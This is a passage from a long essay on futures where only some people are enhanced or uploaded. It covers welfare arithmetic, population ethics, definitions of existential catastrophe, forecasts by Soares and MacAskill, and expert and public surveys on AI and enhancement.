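The 99.99 percent is simple arithmetic, but the 90 percent depends on how quickly extra wealth stops helping people. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the bus driver starts at 50 and gains five units each time her wealth doubles. Suppose also that the human population stays the same size and humans divide their share equally.

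| Total wealth compared with today | Humans' wealth under the mixed policy, compared with today | Her welfare if humans get everything | Her welfare under the mixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | one-tenth | 100 | 33 |
| 1 million times | 100 times | 150 | 83 |
| 10 trillion times | 1 billion times | 266 | 200 |

The last row corresponds roughly to the ratio of the Sun's output to the energy people use today. In that row, the mixed policy is 75 percent as good for her as giving everything to humans, so the 90 percent figure requires the benefits of wealth to diminish faster than assumed here as wealth grows. If nobody benefited from having more than a thousand times today's wealth, the mixed policy would be just as good for her once total wealth had grown ten-million-fold. But giving humans only 0.01 percent would be disastrous early on, because total wealth has to grow 10,000-fold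 before that share matches what people have now. The percentage should therefore start much higher.

Positional goods are a harder problem. If the bus driver wants to be among the richest or most powerful people alive, growth can't give her that while others own 99.99 percent of everything. The same is true if she wants an equal say in what happens to distant galaxies.

Some people also have linear preferences, meaning that twice the resources would be twice as good for them. For example, someone might want as many human families as possible to exist. For that person, the mixed policy is worth only 0.01 percent as much as giving everything to humans, so he would rather fight if he had a one in 5,000 chance (0.02 percent) of winning everything. A person who wanted as many happy minds of any kind as possible would not object to the mixed policy for this reason.

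Someone also has to enforce the division. In the last row of the table, humans' tiny share is still a billion times today's wealth, and it could support an immense number of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would take everything from humans and let them die out if they were no longer useful. An agreement alone wouldn't stop a stronger group from doing this, just as it wouldn't protect a separate territory for the unenhanced.

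Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most of the new minds to want to keep the arrangement. They compare this to protecting people with disabilities, white rhinos and the British royal family, all of whom cost money to support. Parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient would face strong criticism, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds may be different, because programmers have to give a new mind some preferences and might avoid causing the inner conflict that an engineered person would feel. This defence is much weaker for uploads. An uploaded accountant already has her own wishes, and changing them to make her support the unenhanced would be a serious wrong. The mixed policy may therefore be harder to secure with enhanced people than with minds built from scratch.

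### When enhanced people can copy themselves

Numbers might matter most, because software can be copied so quickly. Suppose the imagined country pays everyone an equal income from a fixed fund. If uploads copied themselves until the population reached a billion, each payment would fall to a hundredth of what it was. A digital mind might be able to live on that, but the bus driver could not. If the state instead spent the money wherever it supported the most life, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for her, in Shulman and Bostrom's comparison.

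Whether the extra copies make the world better depends on how we compare populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, while the average view divides that sum by the number of people. The two views can rank outcomes differently once the population grows. The table starts from the earlier world B, with ten enhanced people at 500 and ninety unenhanced people at 55.

| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
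|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 9,950 | 99.5 |
| B with 1,000 copies at 10 | 1,100 | 19,950 | 18 |
| The same, but the unenhanced fall to 5 | 1,100 | 15,450 | 14 |
| 1,000 copies at 500, and the unenhanced fall to 5 | 1,100 | 505,450 | 460 |

If nobody else is affected, an extra person with any positive welfare raises the total, but she raises the average only if she is better off than the existing average. The total and average views therefore differ on every copy whose welfare is between 0 and 99.5. This could easily matter in practice, because competition might push copies' wages down to the cost of running them. In the third row, ninety people lose almost everything they have, yet the outcome is still a large improvement on B under the total view.

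The total view implies that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten thousand people with a welfare of 1 have a total of 10,000, while the hundred people at 90 in world D have a total of 9,000.

The average view avoids this but has other strange results. It implies that a copy with a welfare of 90 makes B worse, even if he loves his life and harms no one. If everyone alive were suffering at minus 50, adding people who suffered at minus 40 would be an improvement on this view. Nor does it protect the unenhanced, since in the last row the copies are so happy that the average rises to 460 while the bus driver's welfare falls from 55 to 5.

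A person-affecting view gives more protection to people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, nobody has a duty to create copies, and everyone has a duty not to create them if that would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom think few people would accept this version, which implies, for example, that there is no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A more moderate view gives existing people extra weight but still counts new lives. On most views, nobody should create minds whose lives would be worse than not existing.

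Even counting the copies is difficult. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the same one. If a thousand copies had identical experiences, it would be unclear whether there were a thousand lives or one. Copies that lived different lives would be easier to count separately. Owners might also delete copies often and replace them with newer versions. Ten copies living a year each seems worse than one copy living ten years if each copy wanted to go on living, because ten minds would die young instead of one dying later. The two would be equally good if only the sum of good years mattered.

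Once the copies exist, person-affecting views no longer protect the bus driver, because the copies are existing people too. A state that wanted to limit their claims fairly would have to act before anyone created them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it could require anyone who makes copies to deposit enough money to support them, and that copies could share their creator's vote, so nobody could win an election by multiplying. They ask whether we would accept the same rules for ordinary people with the same powers. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, most countries would surely limit how many they had. A state could make such a rule without claiming that the copies matter less. But if it allowed a thousand copies and then refused to keep them running, it would be letting a thousand people die.

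## Comparing the outcome with the best achievable future

Copies and descendants may one day vastly outnumber the people alive when enhancement arrives. If their lives count, a partial gain affects far more than the welfare of the former bus driver and the enhanced people around her. Some philosophers therefore judge an outcome by the share of potential value it achieves, where potential value is the value of the best future people could still reach.

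Measured against the best achievable future, the large differences between worlds in the four-world table almost disappear. Suppose that settling other stars could eventually give the hundred people's descendants a total welfare of 10 million. World A, with 5,000, achieves 0.05 percent of that. World B, where ten people are enhanced, achieves 0.1 percent, and the equal world D achieves 0.09 percent. Whether people in either B or D ever settle other stars matters far more than which of the two worlds is better.

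In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) assigns extinction a value of zero and the best feasible future a value of 100 percent, and uses gambles to define the values in between. A partial gain is worth 10 percent if getting it for certain is as good as a 10 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Someone can accept that figure and still think it very wrong to gamble with other people's lives. But anyone who thinks the certain gain is better than the gamble must value it above 10 percent.

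MacAskill uses this scale to argue that improving the future is worth working on, as well as survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding extinction and similar disasters this century, and that the future it then gets has, on average, 10 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk would add 2 percentage points (20 percent of 10). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 (80 percent of 90). He says these figures are close to his own views, but accepts that improving the future may be harder than reducing the risk.

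Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the view, common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that the outcome will be effectively all or nothing. A partial gain doesn't fit that view, because nobody dies but much of the potential value may be missing.

### Can a comfortable future be an existential catastrophe?

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

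Neither definition requires anyone to die or be unhappy. Bostrom includes futures in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it can, but in a way that permanently limits it to a small part of the possible value. Ord includes lasting dystopias that a small group forces on everyone else, and others that most inhabitants want because they are mistaken about what matters.

A partial gain would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. If the unenhanced had little influence for a century and then regained it, with the same futures still open, the country would have treated them badly but kept its potential. But if an enhanced council gave every distant galaxy to a few owners who wanted only monuments to themselves, on terms that machines would enforce forever, that would be an existential catastrophe. It would happen on the day the council signed, even though nobody's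 daily life would change.

The loss also has to be large, but the definitions set no exact threshold. MacAskill uses the term for a near-total loss of value, so a future with 10 percent of the best achievable value might not qualify, though it could count as Bostrom's "small part". The label matters little, since 90 percent of the possible value would be lost either way.

Both definitions concern humanity or intelligent life as a whole. If enhanced people built a magnificent civilisation in space and kept the unenhanced comfortable but permanently powerless on Earth, that outcome might not count as an existential catastrophe under either definition. The bus driver could still rightly complain of domination, so anyone who cares about her influence can't rely on efforts to prevent existential catastrophe to protect it.

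### From strong utopia to strong dystopia

In 2022 Nate Soares published forecasts on a seven-step scale that came largely from his colleague Rob Bensinger. The percentages in the table are Soares's forecasts for a world in which people never develop advanced AI or radical enhancement.

| Outcome | Meaning | In general | If no aliens intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of potential value | 3% | 14% |
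| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
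| Unconscious meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0 |

Soares's forecast odds, from strong utopia down to weak dystopia, are 1:5:7:5:14:1 in general and 10:50:2:5:5:1 if no aliens intervene. They give people an 18 percent chance of some kind of utopia, or 82 percent if no aliens intervene. The gap is large because Soares guesses that people without superintelligence would have an 80 percent chance of losing control to aliens or to AI that aliens had built. The 20 percent chance of avoiding this accounts for about 16 of the 18 percentage points.

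He calls the numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He also thinks the scenario is unrealistic, and he has to imagine that people live in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping them from building the technology. A partial gain has both advanced AI and enhanced people, so the 82 percent is not the chance that the bus driver's world turns out well. But his optimism depends on an assumption that is also relevant to her world, that groups are always free to leave and try new ways of living when the old ones fail. He sees a big chance that, without that freedom, society gets stuck in a bad state and never makes much use of the stars.

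A partial gain could fall almost anywhere on the scale. The benchmarks for "weak utopia" and "pretty good" involve filling the whole reachable universe. If enhanced people never left the solar system, their future would probably be one of the two "meh" outcomes, however happy everyone was. If they spread through the galaxies and lived well there, their future could be a utopia even if the unenhanced had no say in it.

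The steps also cover very different ranges of value. A weak utopia could achieve 90 percent of potential value or less than 1 percent. Soares can therefore consistently think that giving up superintelligence would probably make the future orders of magnitude worse, and that a weak utopia is the most likely result for people who do without it and meet no aliens.

### A prediction market that may never pay

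In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the prediction website Manifold, people bet play money on what the reason will be if things go well. An outcome counts as "okay" if it achieves at least 20 percent of the maximum attainable value and existing people don't suffer death or any other awful fate. Yudkowsky measures that maximum by what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown wiser together.

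The bus driver's fate isn't awful, unless permanent powerlessness counts as awful in itself. Whether her world is "okay" therefore depends mostly on whether it meets the 20 percent threshold. It might if the enhanced used the rest of the universe well, but a comfortable society around one star would fall short unless extra resources stop adding much value very early.

One option is that humanity coordinates to delay powerful AI until it has developed enhancement, uploading or something similar. In a copy of the market from 23 February 2026, this option stood at 3 percent. The leading option, at 19 percent, was that something like today's training methods just works and produces an AI that is reliably kind. The 3 percent is a share of the okay outcomes, not the overall chance of a delay. The option also doesn't specify how many people get enhanced, so it could come true even if only some people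 were.

It is hard to see how anyone could settle this market. A judge would have to know how good the best attainable future was and how much of that value people would go on to achieve, and finding out might take millions of years. The judge would also need a theory of value that the traders accepted. If AI kills everyone, no traders will be alive to receive their winnings.

Even a correct bet may be a poor investment. A share bought at 3 percent would pay about 33 times its price, but a trader who could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere would match that return in 72 years. One trader on Manifold urged another to sell and bet on questions that would resolve sooner. A different trader reported buying enough of one option to raise its price from 1 to 8 percent, based on a philosophical hunch about consciousness. The price is therefore better read as a sign of a few enthusiasts' mood than as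 a forecast.

### Why one flaw might cost most of the value

An argument by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse implies that even very good futures could fall short of the twenty percent threshold. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who live in peace, do almost anything they like and have restored the Earth's natural environment. They list ways it could be badly flawed without its inhabitants noticing. It might be far too small, or treat digital minds as property. Its people might devote all their resources to pleasure when knowledge and friendship mattered more, or the other way round.

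One item on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list is very close to a partial gain. Some people live short, limited, natural lives, while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful enhanced or digital ones. They say such a world could involve a moral catastrophe if inequality is bad in itself. People who accept Parfit's levelling-down objection will reject that premise, but another item on the list may worry them.

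If the value of a future were a sum, a single flaw would cost only its own share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it may be closer to a product. Happiness, freedom, diversity and other factors each get a score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is all the scores multiplied together. With five factors at 50 percent, this gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. A future that scores 90 percent on four factors and 5 percent on the fifth also comes to about 3 percent, although its average score is 73 percent. If one of the factors is how widely people share control over events, a partial gain could be excellent in every other way and still lose nearly all its value.

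Individual lives seem to work a little like this. A person with good friends, enough money and work she loves may still have a life far below the best if she is in constant severe pain.

But the result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. Anyone can lower the answer by splitting one factor into two, such as freedom into freedom of speech and freedom of movement. Yudkowsky similarly warns on his market's page that people can make any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough necessary steps. Multiplication also implies that a world with no diversity is worth no more than extinction, however happy its people are, which is hard to believe.

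The factors may not be independent either. In the version that MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, each of five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the others are. The average future is then worth about 3 percent of the maximum, and fewer than one in a thousand futures reach half of it. If a society that did well on one factor always did equally well on the others, all five scores would be equal. The average future would then be worth 17 percent of the maximum, and about one in eight would reach half. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a society that reasons well about digital minds will probably reason well about other things too.

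### If a good future is nearly enough

Whether a partial gain falls far short of the best achievable future also depends on how value grows with the number of good lives. On a linear view, twice as many good lives are twice as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, and the bus driver's country would achieve far less.

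Filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some ways of using them may be far better than others. In a preliminary survey that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If very different minds could have much better experiences than any human, the life of an enhanced person with a welfare of 500 might be as far below the best life as the bus driver's is below his.

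Alternatively, value might level off. Suppose it equals

n / (n + 1)

where n is the number of solar systems full of good lives. One such system achieves 50 percent of the maximum, and nine achieve 90 percent. A comfortable future around a single star is then already halfway to the best that anyone could do, and settling a few more stars makes it nearly perfect.

Views on which value levels off are attractive mainly because they avoid reckless gambles. On a linear view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in the solar system. Most people would find that absurd, and MacAskill and Moorhouse treat it as a serious reason to consider the alternative.

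They reply that most of these views are demanding anyway. If the value of the whole universe levels off, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so twice as many good human lives are still about twice as good.

A view can avoid this by counting only the difference humanity makes, but misery then poses a problem. Suppose people settle 10^22 stars, and the lives around one of them are as bad as the others are good. If good and bad level off separately, by the formula above, the good is worth almost 100 percent and the bad is worth minus 50 percent, so one miserable solar system halves the total value.

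If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, that solar system makes almost no difference. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system raises the value of the future from zero to 50 percent, which seems just as strange. In a partial gain, the miserable lives might belong to copied workers who earn only enough to keep running, so the two versions could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the enhanced had built something wonderful.

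MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that near-best futures are probably not easy to reach. Their examples show that it is hard to write a good formula in which value levels off. But many people will judge a guaranteed good world better than a one in 100,000 chance of a cosmic one, and will be more confident in that judgment than in any formula for adding up value across galaxies. For them, a comfortable partial gain may be fairly close to the best outcome, and its flaws have more to do with inequality and unchecked power than with unsettled galaxies.

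### Would a narrow group be more likely to miss the best?

If the best futures are a narrow target, people will probably reach one only if somebody aims at it, and enhanced people might aim better than everyone else. Soares thinks the best future would look unrecognisably alien, and that limiting intelligence would rule out most of the possibilities. If unenhanced minds can't have the best experiences, enhanced people may be the first to learn what those experiences are like.

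They might also agree about what to do with that knowledge. If everyone who reflected carefully came to hold the correct moral view and wanted to act on it, even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this possibility in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in their Forethought series, and find it unlikely.

People today agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may break down when people can pursue exactly what they want. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk, where people who start together could end up much farther apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres. Enhancement would take that reflection further, and those who stayed human, those who enhanced themselves and those who uploaded might reach quite different moral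 views.

It is doubtful that enhanced people would converge on the same values, whether or not moral truths exist independently of what people think. If such truths exist, the correct view may be so strange that people who learned it would not want to follow it. If they don't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Greater intelligence would help enhanced people correct mistakes about facts and logic, but that may not be enough to make them agree.

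Wealth would not make them generous either. Billionaires now hold about $16 trillion, which would bring them $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that return. Forethought expects that, to some extent, people who already have everything they want for themselves will spend the rest on others, but an enhanced person could have selfish wants that never run out, such as more copies of himself or another thousand years of bliss.

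Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different values, who could divide up space much as in Stratified Utopia and each get nearly everything they wanted. This could work even if perhaps only one person in a million held the correct view, provided those people had something to bargain with.

This is less likely if a small group is in control, because the group may not include anyone with the right values. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values and would act on them. A country of ten million would have about 1,000 such people. If the 200,000 enhanced people were a random sample, they would include about 20, which might be enough. But if 200 of the enhanced made all the important decisions, the chance that even one of them had the right values would be only about 2 percent. The real chance could be lower, since people who seek power, or whose parents bought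 them an advantage, are unlikely to be a random sample.

How much the concentration of control matters depends on whether trade works. If it doesn't, and each person in control gets an equal share of the universe, the minority who are right get one part in 10,000 on average, however many people share control, though concentration makes their share more variable. If trade works, a tiny share can secure most of the value, so it is much better for the minority to be certain of a small share than to have a small chance of a large one.

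Sharing power more widely has dangers too. Forethought warns that one group could threaten to create something another group hates, such as suffering animals, unless it gets what it wants. There could be more threats if more groups had the power to bargain, and carrying out even a few could destroy much of the future's value. A majority might also ban something that only a minority understood to be valuable. In the bus driver's country, the 98 percent who are unenhanced could vote to forbid the kinds of mind that would have made the future best.

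Narrow control therefore probably makes people more likely to miss the best future, but the argument for sharing power is weaker without good protection for minorities and against threats. Forethought reports that working through convergence and trade first raised MacAskill's estimate of the value of the future, if humanity survives, from under 1 percent of its potential to nearly 10 percent. After further analysis he settled on 5 to 10 percent. These are personal judgements, but they show that someone well informed and optimistic about trade can still expect the future to fall far short of the best.

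### Aiming for a good position instead of a final destination

MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision of the best future, because nobody knows what the best future looks like. He suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In viatopia, the risk of existential catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures were still open. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* adds that better arguments should win out over time, and that these arrangements should be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

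A partial gain could meet some of these conditions. For example, enhanced people might run the country for fifty years but leave the distant galaxies unclaimed and let anyone who wanted an implant have one. If unenhanced people could still remove them from office, the unenhanced group's limited influence might be a stage on the way to something better. But if enhanced people had already divided up the galaxies, or only they could change the rules, the country would have lost much of what makes viatopia valuable, even if it was peaceful and rich.

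The demand for stability could also conflict with keeping options open. An enhanced council could claim that its own rule was the stable arrangement, and that letting the bus driver's representatives overturn it would endanger the future. A more convincing arrangement would protect people's ability to change their minds and replace their rulers, without protecting any particular rulers. Someone would still have to judge whether the better arguments were winning, and if only the enhanced could follow those arguments, the bus driver would have to trust their judgment.

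## How these futures are estimated and compared

No country has had both advanced AI and enhanced people, so nobody can check how often such countries turn out well. People judge these futures by writing scenarios, surveying experts and the public, testing their own preferences for bias, and combining conflicting moral views.

### Writing scenarios

A scenario writer starts with assumptions about technology and people's motives and describes a future in which they fit together, without estimating how likely it is. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* compares many such descriptions and separates those that specify a destination, such as a treaty that gives humanity a fixed part of the universe, from those that specify a "generator", a process that should lead to good outcomes whatever they look like. One such process is a rule that communities may live as they like, as long as anyone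 can leave. People who choose a destination have to know what is worth aiming for and may close off other options to reach it, while choosing a process doesn't require that knowledge but doesn't guarantee any particular result.

A partial gain is a destination, because its definition covers who ends up with welfare and influence but not how they got there. A process could lead to it without anyone having designed it to. Suppose the bus driver's country lets everyone take or refuse an implant, gives everyone a vote, and stops communities from trapping their members. Even under these rules, which sound fair, competition might put enhanced people in nearly every important post within a generation. The overview describes a similar worry about pluralism, that some ways of life could disappear through competition even if nobody banned them. Anyone who supports the process should therefore ask whether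 its rules would let the country notice and reverse such a drift.

The overview also finds that most visions describe a stable end state but not the dangerous transition to it, when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for bargaining don't exist yet and it isn't settled who will hold power. During that period, groups might compete in a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives.

The imagined country has the same gap, since its story begins with two hundred thousand enhanced people already on the boards and courts. A fuller story would have to explain how strong enhancement reached adults before machines ran the committees, who owned the machines in the meantime, and why voters gave up their leverage while they still had it. The timing is the hardest part to explain, because advanced AI is likely to arrive before strong enhancement. If the story had dates, the country would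 probably be ruled by unenhanced owners of AI, or by AI itself, well before the enhanced were old enough to take over.

Writers can also disagree about a partial gain because they picture enhancement differently or fear different things. The overview draws on Gavin Leech's view that people already use antidepressants, weight-loss drugs and embryo selection mostly to become more normal, meaning healthier, more stable and more attractive. If that continued, enhanced people would be hard to tell from everyone else and would hardly form a ruling class. In visions of merging with AI, people may eventually stop being recognisably human. Someone who thinks a single person with an engineered virus could kill millions may tolerate an enhanced council with a great deal of power, while someone who mainly fears permanent rule by a few will not.

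Vivid scenarios can mislead, because a detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though an invasion is only one way a break could happen.

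A partial gain depends on at least four conditions, from AI leaving people alive to enhanced people actually directing events. If each had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent. The 70 percent is only an illustration, but being easy to imagine doesn't make the bus driver's country likely.

### Asking experts

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers about the long-run effects of AI. In one question, the researchers consider machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100 percent probability among five possible effects on humanity. These range from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

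AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Most of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. In a separate question, researchers estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports a median answer of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and an average of 18.3 percent. About seven in ten researchers also thought that growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

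Researchers could place a partial gain almost anywhere on the five-step question. One who cares about average welfare might call it extremely good, while one who cares about influence might call it bad on balance. The disempowerment question is also ambiguous. If the bus driver and her descendants could never regain their influence, most humans would be permanently disempowered, but the question is about the human species, which includes enhanced people. Two researchers who were certain of the same future could therefore answer 0 percent and 100 percent.

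Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the 2024 round, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question asked about automating every occupation, the reported year for an even chance that this could be done was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts does not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

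The results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10 percent responded, and 1,580 of them remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member chose a range of 40 to 60 percent on a slightly altered version of the disempowerment question. The median answer from AI researchers in 2023 was 5 percent. People worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event, though the altered wording and the two years between the surveys may also explain some of the gap.

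Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underrate how robust the method is. Both could be right, because a well-run survey can still promote an idea. The surveys are good evidence of what publishing researchers think, but those researchers know more about training models than about how countries divide power. Asking the same people repeatedly, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does, would make it easier to tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) returns to a question from the panel's first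 round in 2025.

*Being Human in 2035*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, used a looser method. The center asked technology experts whether people's growing dependence on AI will have changed the experience of being human for better or worse by 2035. About 300 replied in the winter of 2024–25. Half expected good and bad changes in fairly equal measure, 23 percent expected mostly bad changes, and 16 percent expected mostly good ones. Because the center chose whom to invite instead of drawing a random sample, these percentages describe only the people who answered.

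The essays that came with the answers are more informative, if only because their predictions differ so much. The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin thinks people may gradually become like drones in an ant colony, doing assigned tasks efficiently with little human contact. Ray Schroeder, a retired university administrator, expects AI to make people less selfish and more aware of how their actions affect others.

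Elon's canvass and the AI Impacts surveys ask about humanity or human life as a whole, so they don't measure the split between enhanced and unenhanced people. One contributor to a later Elon study, the technology analyst R. Ray Wang (2026), expects people with built-in AI to compete with "natural" humans, and the rich to become smarter and stronger while other classes fall behind, but this is one person's prediction. He also thinks people have a right to remain unmodified. A better survey would have each expert estimate the welfare and influence of a typical enhanced person and of a typical unenhanced person in, say, 2080. Each expert would also need to estimate how many people will be enhanced, since the same estimates of welfare and influence could describe a country with a tiny enhanced elite or one with a small excluded minority.

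### Asking the public

The best-known public surveys on enhancement come from the Pew Research Center, which recruits a large panel of Americans by random sampling and questions them online. In March 2016, Pew asked 4,726 adults about brain chips that would greatly improve healthy people's concentration and information processing, and about gene editing that would greatly reduce a healthy baby's risk of disease. Sixty-nine percent were very or somewhat worried about brain chips, and 68 percent about gene editing. About a third would want a chip themselves, while nearly half would want gene editing for their baby. Almost three-quarters thought brain chips would increase inequality because at first only the wealthy could get them.

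Pew surveyed people on the subject again in November 2021, with a sample of 10,260. Fifty-six percent said widespread use of brain chips would be a bad idea for society, 13 percent said it would be a good idea, and the rest weren't sure. People were evenly divided on gene editing for babies, with 30 percent on each side. Fifty-seven percent said widespread brain chips would widen the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans, and 10 percent said they would narrow it. Seventy-eight percent wouldn't want a chip, but 60 percent thought most people would feel pressure to get one if chips became common.

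In 2016 Pew described a period when only the rich could buy the chips, and in 2021 it described widespread use. Someone who expects prices to fall could consistently say yes to the first question about inequality and no to the second, so the difference between nearly three-quarters in 2016 and 57 percent in 2021 doesn't show that worries about inequality fell.

Acceptance also depends on the purpose of the enhancement. When Pew surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 60 percent accepted gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of disease later in life, but only 14 percent accepted it to make a baby more intelligent. In a survey of about 6,800 Americans that Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, 38 percent said they would probably screen embryos to slightly improve their child's chance of attending a top college, if the service were free and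 safe and they were already using IVF. Twenty-eight percent would use gene editing for the same purpose. These figures are compatible with Pew's, because a parent can think society would be better off without a technology and still use it for her own child, as Sparrow's argument about a rat race predicts.

Newer surveys mostly ask about AI instead. In 2025 Pew found that 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less optimism, with 33 percent of practitioners and 10 percent of the public viewing AI's long-term impact favourably. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a Cybernews poll from October 2026, in which 48.5 percent of AI researchers expected a good long-term effect on humanity. The poll had only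 103 respondents, so even with a random sample its margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

None of these surveys asked people whether they would choose to be enhanced in a world where AI does nearly all the work. Someone who refuses a brain chip today may be worried about surgery and hackers, or may not need one to keep a job. In the bus driver's country there are few jobs to keep, but a person who refuses might lose any chance of following what the committees do. People who have never faced that choice can't tell a pollster much about what they would decide.

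### Checking for status quo bias

People may also prefer to stay unenhanced just because they already are. The economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten in each group kept what they had, although students who could choose freely between the two split fairly evenly.

In a 2006 article in *Ethics*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test for this kind of bias. Suppose someone thinks that raising a quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad overall. The test is to ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If she says yes, she believes the present level is at or near the best possible one and should explain why. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

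The bus driver's neighbour, who could afford an implant but refused one, can try this on himself. He wouldn't take a pill that made his memory worse, so he needs to explain why he also refuses to improve it. He may have good reasons. The operation is risky and the device would depend on a company he doesn't trust, while a pill that lowered his memory would have neither drawback. These reasons explain his refusal without implying that his current memory is ideal, but he should be willing to reconsider if a safe technique that doesn't depend on such a company becomes available.

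Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, for people who cite the risks and costs of change. In a version set in the neighbour's town, a chemical leaks into the water and will slowly damage everyone's memory. Doctors offer a permanent treatment that improves memory just enough to cancel the damage, and the neighbour accepts it. Years later the chemical disappears, so everyone's memory is about to rise above its original level. Should the town put something in the water to stop that?

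If the objector would not want to undo the gain in memory, he prefers the higher level once reaching it no longer requires a deliberate change. His original objection then probably came from the risks of changing, or from simple bias, and not from better memory itself. If he would want to undo the gain, he needs some other reason to think the old level was better.

One objection is that some quantities are already near their best level. Body temperature, for example, is best kept at about 37 degrees because the body's chemistry works best there. Bostrom and Ord accept such explanations and ask only that people give them. Evolution is a weak reason to think that memory or intelligence is near its best level, because it favoured people who had many surviving children when food was scarce, rather than people who were good at modern mental tasks such as following a government budget.

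The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it reasonable to want to keep a valuable thing that exists even if something slightly better could replace it. Jacob Nebel has developed this into a reply to Bostrom and Ord. A parent wouldn't swap her child for a more talented one, and few people would call that bias. If the neighbour values how he thinks now in the same way, he can reject a change in either direction. He could also keep the accidental gain in the double reversal, because by then it would have become part of the life he wants to preserve. The reply is a good defence of keeping one's own mind as it is, but it gives much less reason to stop other people from changing theirs.

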